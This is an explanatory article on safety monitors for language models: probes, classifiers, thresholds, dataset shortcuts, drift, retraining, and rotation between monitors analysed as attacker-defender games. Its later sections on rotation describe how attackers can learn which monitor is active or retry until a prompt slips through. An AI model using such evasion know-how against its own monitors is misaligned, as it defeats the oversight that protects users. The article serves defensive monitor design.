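# Rotating and periodically retraining AI monitoring models to prevent overfitting

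## How monitoring models become specialised or out of date

An AI monitoring model, or monitor, watches another AI system and flags inputs, outputs or internal states as harmful or suspicious. Developers add monitors because safety training does not reliably stop a language model from helping with harmful requests. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse, still work. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) treat the monitor as a second layer of defence behind safety training.

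Most monitors look for misuse by people. Others look for misbehaviour by the AI system itself. For example, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it would monitor for misaligned behaviour in all the tool-using work the model does for outside users. A guardrail is a monitor that screens a language model's prompts and answers and can block them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails partly by whether they act before the prompt reaches the model, while the model computes its answer, or afterwards.

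Developers train a monitor on past examples and then run it on new inputs, which can lead to errors. Operators can try to limit these errors by rotating between several monitors, widening the training data, or retraining. Which of these helps depends on why the monitor is failing, and monitors fail for at least three largely unrelated reasons.

### Classifiers, prompted models and probes

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a general language model, usually a small one. Developers train it further on examples labelled harmful or harmless until it can usefully score new text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built Anthropic's classifiers this way, using small Claude models and synthetic data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

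A prompted language model needs no extra training to act as a monitor. The operator writes instructions on what to look for, adds the conversation, and takes the verdict from the model's reply. This method is flexible but expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the watched model could double the cost of serving each request.

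A probe is a small classifier trained on the watched model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activation x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1: score = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function. The probe adds very little computation because the watched model already computes the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters, which reduced output speed by 0.6% when it ran on one additional graphics processor. When both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, this probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor built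 on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

Operators also chain different types of monitor together. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest to a prompted model. The prompted model handled under a tenth of the prompts, but the cascade missed fewer attacks than the prompted model did alone.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Classifiers and probes produce scores, and an operator chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot raise either, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

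Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful and 999,000 harmless. The top two rows below show the daily alarms if the monitor catches 90% of the harmful prompts. The bottom row accounts for the stricter threshold also catching fewer harmful prompts.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
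| 1% | 90% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 700 | 999 | 41% |

The last column is the precision, π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR), where π is the share of prompts that are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, uses this formula to correct for the rarity of real misuse. The correction is large, since the monitor in the top row would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful.

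Deployed systems can flag a smaller share of prompts than any row of the table. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 prompts per million, while the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. Since 500 flags cannot include 900 true ones, either harmful prompts in that narrow domain are much rarer than one in a thousand or the system misses many of them. The first seems more likely.

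False positives are a bigger problem when monitoring agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40% per task when a harmless task gets ten independent checks, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Researchers often report AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing monitors, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would choose. Gao found a probe with an AUC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set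 in advance, but it is enough to show that a monitor with a high AUC can have a very low detection rate at a given threshold.

### Overfitting, drift and a changed model

Overfitting means learning features of the training data that do not hold on other data. An overfitted monitor has this fault from the day it is released. Builders typically assemble training sets by combining existing collections of attacks with existing collections of ordinary text. As Fomin (2026) explains in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier can then score well by recognising where an example came from. If every email from the Enron archive is harmless and every prompt from a jailbreak collection is harmful, for instance, email formatting predicts the label perfectly. Such a feature is called a dataset shortcut.

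Cross-validation, the usual test, does not catch this shortcut. Researchers shuffle all the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest, so examples from the same datasets appear in both the training and test sets, and the shortcut still works. When Fomin held out whole datasets instead, AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points, depending on the monitored model. A training set can also be too narrow without such a shortcut. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

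Drift is change over time in the data a monitor receives, or in the relation between that data and the correct label. It can degrade a monitor that was sound at release. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish virtual drift from real drift in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear while old examples keep their labels. A new jailbreak template usually causes virtual drift, since a request for help with a nerve agent is harmful whatever story surrounds it. In real drift, the correct label for the same input changes, as happens when a developer changes which requests are allowed. Anthropic warns that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model may change in this way as the company learns from their use. Either kind of drift can be abrupt or gradual, and old patterns can return.

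Besides attackers, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) lists ordinary change in language and users who mix several languages as causes. It stresses that the failure is silent, because correct labels may arrive days or weeks late, if at all. In the example above, if a new jailbreak cut the true positive rate from 90% to 50%, the operator would receive 400 fewer alarms a day, out of 10,890 at the 1% setting, which would look like a quiet day.

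Changes to the watched model can also make a monitor out of date, even when the users, their prompts and the rules stay the same. This mainly affects probes, because fine-tuning the watched model alters its activations while the probe still applies weights fitted to the old ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information is usually still present in the activations, but in a different direction. Guardrails that read only text are easier to reuse when the watched model changes.

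Sometimes an update preserves the ranking of prompts but makes the old threshold unsuitable. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now score above the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that the false positive rate in one case rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUC barely changed. In the example, the higher rate would produce about 151,000 false alarms a day.

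People confuse these faults because they all show up as missed attacks or extra alarms. A stored set of labelled prompts helps to tell them apart. If the monitor's results on those prompts change when the new version of the watched model processes them, the update caused the fault. If the results stay the same while performance on recent traffic gets worse, the traffic has drifted. If the monitor did badly on an unfamiliar dataset from the start, neither an update nor drift is needed to explain it.

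### Rotation, shuffling and retraining

Rotation means switching between several monitors, at random or on a schedule. It is best suited to stopping an attacker who refines prompts against a fixed monitor until one gets through. It adds no new data, so it doesn't fix any of the three faults inside the monitors themselves. Random rotation catches any given attack at the average of the monitors' detection rates. If one monitor catches the attack 90% of the time and another 10%, switching evenly between them catches it 50% of the time, which is worse than always using the better one. The case for rotation therefore depends on the attacker not knowing which monitor is in use and on the monitors having different blind spots, though monitors trained on the same collections may well share blind spots.

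"Shuffling" can mean mixing training data from several sources or putting the same examples in a new random order. Mixing is aimed at overfitting, and it helps in principle because a quirk of one source predicts less when other sources contradict it. But if each source is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, the model can still use the source as a shortcut, and the standard corrections that Fomin tried, such as reweighting examples, did not close the gap. Reordering the same examples changes even less.

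The other meaning is reassigning which monitor watches what, for instance swapping the monitors of two products every week. This is rotation, and it has the same strengths and limits. The one extra hazard is that a probe is tied to a particular model's activations and cannot simply be moved to another model.

Periodic retraining happens at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone has seen a fault, while triggered retraining follows a signal such as rising error, detected drift, a new attack or an update of the watched model. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that predict failures in data centres, calls retraining "informed" when a drift detector triggers it. Both periodic and triggered retraining can correct drift if the new training data include correctly labelled examples of the new attacks or the new kinds of ordinary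 use. An update of the watched model is an obvious trigger, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining classifiers that depend on a model's internal representations at every update. If updates fall on random days, a monthly schedule would leave a classifier broken by an update in place for about two weeks on average.

Drift detectors that track errors need correct labels, which arrive late. Detectors that compare old and new inputs need no labels, but they miss cases where the correct answer to an unchanged input is now different. *What Changed?* (2026), a paper on telling the types of drift apart, advises retraining only for real drift. For virtual drift, it recommends reweighting or collecting data and warns that retraining wastes labels. Cossu and colleagues argue that virtual drift can also require an updated model, because the old one may never have learned the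 right decision boundary for the new inputs. Their view seems to fit jailbreaks better, because collecting examples of a new attack does not help until a model is trained on them.

Retraining on the same narrow data tends to reproduce the old fault, because training selects whatever features predict the labels in that data. If email formatting predicted "harmless" last month, it still does. Fomin's main probes are an extreme case because, with fixed settings, their fitting procedure is deterministic, so a second run on the same examples returns the same probe. Larger networks vary between runs because their starting values are random, and one run may happen to generalise better, but nothing in the data makes that more likely.

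Retraining can also cause forgetting, a loss of accuracy on earlier threats after training on new ones. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues distinguish a sliding window, which keeps only the newest data, from full-history retraining, which keeps everything. The sliding window takes less compute but makes forgetting more likely, which is a danger when old jailbreaks come back. Because human labels are expensive, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposed self-labelling for jailbreak detection, which uses the monitor's own predictions as labels for the new data. A monitor retrained this way may learn to repeat its own mistakes.

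Even a successful retraining changes the scores, so the operator has to set the threshold again. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to set it with confidence 1 − δ at a false positive rate of α as log δ / log(1 − α). At 95% confidence, that is 59 cases for a rate of 5% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

### What different studies can answer

Cross-dataset tests train a monitor on some collections and test it on one it has never processed. They measure overfitting directly, but not how performance changes over time. Attack experiments test whether someone who knows the defence can get past it, and whether switching between monitors makes that harder. The results apply only to attackers as skilled as those in the experiment. Researchers also replay dated prompts in their original order to find out whether regular retraining would have kept up with real events, though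 a replay cannot show how attackers would have responded to the retrained monitor. Simulations fix the moment and size of a change in advance, so researchers can compare schedules and the resources they use under identical conditions, but the change is invented rather than observed. Reports from deployed systems describe what operators do and what happened next, usually without an unchanged monitor running alongside for comparison.

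## Tests on datasets the monitor has never seen

To find out how much standard tests overstate a monitor's performance, Fomin combined 18 public datasets with a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, web pages or other material to hijack the model that reads it. The harmless prompts come from sources such as the Enron emails and collections of everyday questions. Fomin ran all the prompts through four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5) and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each user's message.

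### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing works as follows:

1. Set aside all the examples from one dataset.
2. Train a probe on all the other datasets.
3. Use the probe to score the examples set aside.
4. Return that dataset to the pool, set aside the next one, and train a new probe from scratch.
5. When every dataset has had its turn, pool the scores and calculate the overall AUC.

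Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password-guarding task, which left 17 rounds. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.912 on unseen datasets and 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. The probe ranked a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one 8.8% of the time on unseen datasets, 22 times as often as in cross-validation (0.4%).

All four models had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation. On unseen datasets, it fell by 0.080 with Gemma-3-27B, 0.084 with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.154 with Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.165 with Qwen-3.5-2B. The smallest models did worst, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached only 0.910.

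Six of the datasets come with an official test split. For these, Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new examples from a dataset included in training with its accuracy when that whole dataset was left out.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, familiar dataset | Accuracy, unseen dataset | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
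| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Injections, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little. The Enron gap is the most worrying for an operator. Every email in that dataset is harmless, so every error is a false positive. The false positive rate rises from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data contain no Enron emails. A team that relied on the lower rate and then ran the probe on another company's email could get about 20 times as many false alarms as it planned for.

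Results also varied widely between datasets of the same kind. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Results differed between watched models too. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But ranking within single datasets also got worse. On BIPIA, which hides injections in emails, code and tables, the AUC was only 0.655. Mismatched scales are still a fault, because an operator usually has to apply one threshold to all traffic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, keeps a single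 threshold fixed across datasets.

### Why shuffling hides the fault

Ordinary cross-validation misses dataset shortcuts because every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. In Fomin's five-fold version, each round used about 80% of every dataset for training and the other 20% for testing. Reshuffling would only have changed which examples fell in each part. The official test splits have the same weakness, and the probe's AUC on them was 0.997.

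These shortcuts are very effective on this benchmark because six of its 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A monitor that knew only which dataset each prompt came from, and always guessed the more common label for that dataset, would be right about 90% of the time, based on the dataset sizes Fomin gives. The probe was right 81.8% of the time on unseen datasets.

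The dataset a prompt came from is easy to identify. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. With the raw activations, it was right 89.1% of the time.

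Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop. On the five datasets with a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when the dataset was unseen. Mixed datasets can differ in their style of attack and in how they define an attack.

### Coefficient retention

Each feature from a sparse autoencoder ideally corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or email formatting, so Fomin could look for shortcuts feature by feature. A linear classifier gives feature j a coefficient wⱼ, which is positive if the feature counts towards "malicious" and negative if it counts towards "harmless". Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and calculated the feature's retention:

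rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the coefficient after training without dataset i. A retention near 1 means the coefficient shrinks little, whichever dataset is left out. A retention near 0 means it depends on one dataset, and a negative value means removing at least one dataset reverses its sign.

The table below shows an invented example with three datasets.

| Feature | All data | Without emails | Without jailbreaks | Without mixed prompts | Retention |
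|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| Email layout | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.10 |

Email layout appears to be strong evidence of harmlessness only when the email dataset is included. Fomin counted any feature with a retention of 0.5 or less as a shortcut. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama-3.1-8B, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%.

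Retention also doesn't distinguish a quirk of one dataset from a real type of attack that appears in only one dataset. If a single source supplied all the encoded attacks, a feature that detects encoded text would get a low score even though it is useful. The remedies differ because a quirk should be removed, while a rare attack type needs examples from more sources.

Fomin does not claim that the shortcut features cause the gap. Deleting all 14 of them on Llama-3.1-8B changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information.

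### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard corrections, with some tuning but no exhaustive search. Three reweighted examples, two to favour small datasets and one to balance the categories of attack, and these lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Balancing malicious and harmless examples made almost no difference. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises a model for using features that reveal an example's source dataset, raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but its results were unstable across runs. Setting the shortcut features to zero on Gemma-3-27B raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

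Fomin tried to delete the source information directly by finding the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset and removing them before training the probe. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Information about the source and information about harm seem to overlap in the activations, so removing one also damages the other.

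Some of the gap may come from differences between datasets rather than a fault in the monitor. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested monitors trained on one safety dataset against several others and attributed their low precision mainly to different definitions of "harmful". A monitor that correctly applies the definition it was trained on will score lower on a dataset that uses another. Neither more training examples from the original source nor a better algorithm can fix this, so somebody has to decide which definition the deployed monitor should follow.

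### The same gap in released guardrails

Larger fine-tuned guardrails can have even bigger gaps than Fomin's simple probes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data. That is plausible, but the new prompts may simply be harder, since many disguised harmful requests as business or research. A small gap doesn't prove that a guardrail is good, because one that did equally badly on both sets would have no gap.

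*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives stronger evidence about the cause, because Liu could inspect the training data of two of the fifteen prompt-injection detectors tested. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, one detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, more than any other detector. It caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools. Liu searched PIGuard's training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These included none of the attack texts in the BIPIA test, but they did contain emails, tables and a style of attack like those in the test.

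Training on the wording of an attack did not help PIGuard much when the attack appeared in a different format. Its training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases that used those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the cases that used the other nine. A dataset from a new source can therefore contain attacks the monitor was trained on, and removing duplicate sentences from a test set does not make it independent of the training data.

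### More examples or new kinds of example

Several experiments test the amount of training data separately from its variety. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on synthetic injections. The model scored 100% with a random split, partly because 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training (encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages), accuracy was 75.5%. Training on a quarter of the data gave 76.2%, so four times as many examples of the same types did not improve accuracy.

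Adding just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two attack types and harmless prompts. But the training data had no harmless encoded prompts, so the classifier learned to treat encoding as a sign of an attack. On a separate test, the share of harmless encoded prompts it correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Developers who add examples of a new attack also need to add harmless examples that look like it.

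Harmless training examples can also be too narrow. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, retrained a detector with 419 extra harmless prompts that contained security-related language. False positives fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from outside collections. Shire and Kim also tried 100, 200 and 300 extra prompts and found no trend. A team that tested the retrained detector only on prompts like the ones it had added would have concluded that the problem was solved.

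The variety of training data a monitor needs depends on what it monitors. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations improved little beyond 110 to 170 conversations, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed at least 350. The difference came mostly from how well training on one kind of conversation carried over to others. A probe trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction-following. With real conversations, the figures were 0.87 and 0.59. A team can run this test on its own training data before paying for more.

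Keeping the old data can help when retraining a monitor on new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on both synthetic data and samples from the deployment setting did better than probes trained only on the deployment samples, even when there were 256 of them.

A prompted monitor's instructions can overfit too. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf and colleagues (2026) found that simple tuning on synthetic examples carried over to more realistic tasks, but further optimisation brought no improvement and led to overfitting.

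### When monitors transfer well

Monitors sometimes transfer well to new datasets, mostly when the sources resemble each other. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to only 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions. Across 12 small models, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.982 on a test that included three datasets not used for fitting, one of which was HarmBench. Llorente-Saguer had first removed the final punctuation from every prompt. All the AdvBench requests end in a full stop and most of the ordinary instructions do not, so punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly.

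The tests differ, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the 42.8% of HarmBench that Fomin's probe caught. Fomin's figure is a detection rate at a fixed threshold, which can be low even when a probe generally scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. For example, an AUC of 0.982 left a fifth of harmful prompts undetected at a 1% false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer also used only HarmBench's standard requests, which are short and direct like those in AdvBench, while Fomin's version included requests with added context.

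In Fomin's tests, average accuracy on two similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, was 71.1% when only one was missing from training at a time, but 44.6% when both were missing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can therefore overestimate accuracy on unfamiliar data when a dataset similar to the test set stays in the training pool.

Training on one task can also improve a monitor's performance on another. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models to recognise users seeking help with cyberattacks, then asked them whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. This training produced 75% of the improvement gained by training directly on agent transcripts. When only a few agent transcripts were available, adding cyberattack data still helped at a ratio of 14 to 1.

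But Martin and Roger also found monitors that had overfitted to the question they were trained on. A model trained to detect harmful requests was asked whether the user was French in similar conversations, and it still answered "yes" to the harmful ones. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this. Operators who change a fine-tuned monitor's instructions, but not the traffic it watches, should check that it follows the new instructions.

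### Holding out a source at each update

None of these studies retrained a monitor repeatedly on live traffic, so they offer only indirect evidence that retraining on the same sources reproduces the old fault. But Akhi's larger training sets and Shire and Kim's extra prompts both did little to improve performance on unfamiliar prompts.

A random test split would not reveal such a failure, so each update should include a test on a whole source held out of training. The team trains a candidate monitor on the other sources, sets the threshold without using the held-out source, and then measures the true and false positive rates on it. Closely related sources should be held out together. The held-out data needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because false alarms can only be measured on harmless examples. If the team then adds the held-out source and trains a final version for release,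 the test result estimates how well the training method generalises, not how well that exact monitor performs.

The full procedure takes one training run per source. Fomin reports that each run takes minutes for logistic regression but that the procedure could be prohibitive for large fine-tuned classifiers. Leaving out a different source at each update takes fewer runs, but the results would be hard to compare. The gaps in Fomin's table range from 1.2 to 25.4 points, so a better score in March than in February might only mean that March's source was easier. Keeping one additional source permanently out of training would let the team compare updates on the same source.

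Public datasets only approximate the traffic a monitor will receive. Fomin warns that results on them can overstate or understate expected performance, depending on how closely the datasets resemble that traffic. Public datasets also cannot show how performance declines over time. An operator with several products or customer groups can get a more relevant estimate by leaving all the traffic from one of them out of training and testing the monitor on it.

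## Theory and attack experiments on switching between detectors

A monitor that does well on every held-out dataset may still miss some attacks, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. Rotation is meant to make such a find less useful, because even an attacker who has studied every monitor in the pool does not know which one will check the next prompt.

### Rotation as a game

Security researchers often analyse such defences as Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using these games for AI safety. It describes a defender with limited resources and an attacker who observes the defender's strategy before choosing a target. The defender can randomise, in which case the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome.

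With monitors, the defender picks monitor i with probability pᵢ, and monitor i catches attack x with probability dᵢ(x). The expected catch rate is the sum Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ(x). The attacker chooses the attack with the lowest catch rate, so the defender sets the probabilities to make that lowest rate as high as possible:

max over p of [ min over x of Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ(x) ]

Suppose monitor A misses only attack 1 and monitor B misses only attack 2. The table gives the chance of catching each attack, first with these two attacks and then after adding a third that gets past both monitors.

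| | A alone | B alone | Even rotation | Run both, flag if either fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attack 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worst case, attacks 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attack 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, all three attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An even split is the best rotation against attacks 1 and 2. If the defender uses A with probability p, the catch rates are 1 − p for attack 1 and p for attack 2, and the lower of the two is highest when p is 0.5. No choice of p helps against attack 3, because neither monitor ever catches it. Monitors that learned the same dataset shortcuts are likely to share such blind spots.

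Rotation only averages its detectors' catch rates on any given attack, so all of its benefit comes from the attacker having to choose an attack before the detector is drawn. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about network monitoring, where randomising could do no better than the best fixed configuration if the attacker saw the drawn configuration. The probabilities need not be secret, though. In the example, an attacker who knows that the split is even still gets caught half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves a general version of this for classifiers, in which it makes no difference which side commits to its random strategy first.

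### How often to switch

Keeping the draw secret is hard because attackers can usually tell whether a prompt got through. If the service draws a new monitor for every prompt, an attacker can resend attack 1 until it reaches monitor A. The chance of getting through at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 97% for five tries. On average, the attacker sets off one alarm before succeeding. Rotation therefore protects a service little if it only blocks individual prompts, but considerably more if it suspends accounts or calls in a human reviewer after an alarm.

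If the monitor changes only once a week, the attacker can work out which one is active. They try attack 1 first, which succeeds if A is active. If it fails, attack 2 will succeed. After at most one alarm, every attack gets through until the next change. Attackers who share what they learn might set off fewer than one alarm each. Switching at every prompt is safer against someone who needs many harmful answers, since it keeps catching about half of the attempts.

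### When switching beats the best detector

Real monitors miss more than one attack each, and one is usually better than the other. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when switching between two classifiers helps. They studied image classifiers and attackers who make small changes to the input, but their theorem applies to any type of classifier and to other sets of changes.

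Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier fail. Let D be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. Switching beats the better classifier if and only if

D > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case, an even split is best, and the attacker succeeds on a fraction (η₁ + η₂ − D)/2 of the inputs. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier.

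For example, suppose attackers can beat one monitor on 30% of harmful requests and the other on 40%. If D is 20%, even rotation lowers the attacker's success rate from 30% to 25%. If D is only 5%, even rotation raises it to 32.5%, and the operator should use only the first monitor. The theorem also explains the results in the table above. Attacks 1 and 2 have η₁ = η₂ = D = 100%, which gives a success rate of 50%. Attack 3 reduces D to zero, which raises the success rate to 100%.

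Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that, with two classifiers, the attacker's success rate cannot fall below half its rate against the weaker classifier or its full rate against the better one, whichever is lower. They add that a large D is hard to achieve in practice because changes that fool one classifier tend to fool others, an effect called transfer. Their theorem contradicts a claim by the designers of an earlier defence that a 90/10 split was the unique best mix. Two research groups had already broken that defence.

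### Running both monitors instead

An operator with two monitors can also run both on every prompt and raise an alarm if either flags it. This catches every attack that either one catches, so at the same thresholds it is never worse than rotation on a given attack, but it still misses Attack 3.

Running both monitors takes more computing than rotating between them and can raise more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, rotation also flags 1%. Running both flags 1% if the monitors make the same mistakes, 1.99% if their mistakes are independent, and 2% if they never make the same one. On a service with 999,000 harmless prompts a day, that is up to 9,990 additional false alarms. The operator could raise both thresholds until the combined rate returns to 1%, but each monitor would then miss more attacks. Evaluations should compare the two arrangements at the same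 false positive rate. Which one catches more attacks at that rate depends on the monitors.

Running two monitors that need equal compute also doubles the total compute. This hardly matters for probes, but it matters a great deal for large prompted monitors. The case for rotation is therefore strongest when monitors need a lot of compute and the operator can't run a second one on every prompt. Even then, a cascade that sends only the doubtful prompts to a second monitor may be a better use of compute.

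### Moving target defence for image classifiers

Moving target defence is the cybersecurity practice of regularly changing a system so that attackers' knowledge of it goes out of date. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work on fault tolerance in the 1970s. Well-known versions change a network's addresses or the layout of a program's memory. Defenders who use this approach assume that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks require more resources. They have to decide what to change, how to change it and when. For a pool of monitors, that means choosing the members, the switching probabilities and the interval between draws.

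*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studies power grids and suggests that varying the defensive settings makes an attacker's past measurements less useful. A method that chose settings by weighing costs against benefits tended to pick similar ones whenever conditions were similar, and switching helps little if an attacker can predict it.

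In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) applied the idea to neural networks that recognise images. They trained a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network on handwritten digits. For each network they built an attack that slightly altered the images, then tried every attack on every network. The simulated attacker knew all three networks and could learn the switching probabilities, but not which network would classify the next image.

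The first three rows below give the share of altered images that each network got wrong. The last two rows are averages of those rates, and the optimised rotation uses weights of 27%, 6% and 67%.

| | Attack on convolutional | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88% | 52% | 25% | 88% |
| Perceptron | 64% | 98% | 62% | 98% |
| Recurrent | 64% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
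| Even rotation | 72% | 75% | 59% | 75% |
| Optimised rotation | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

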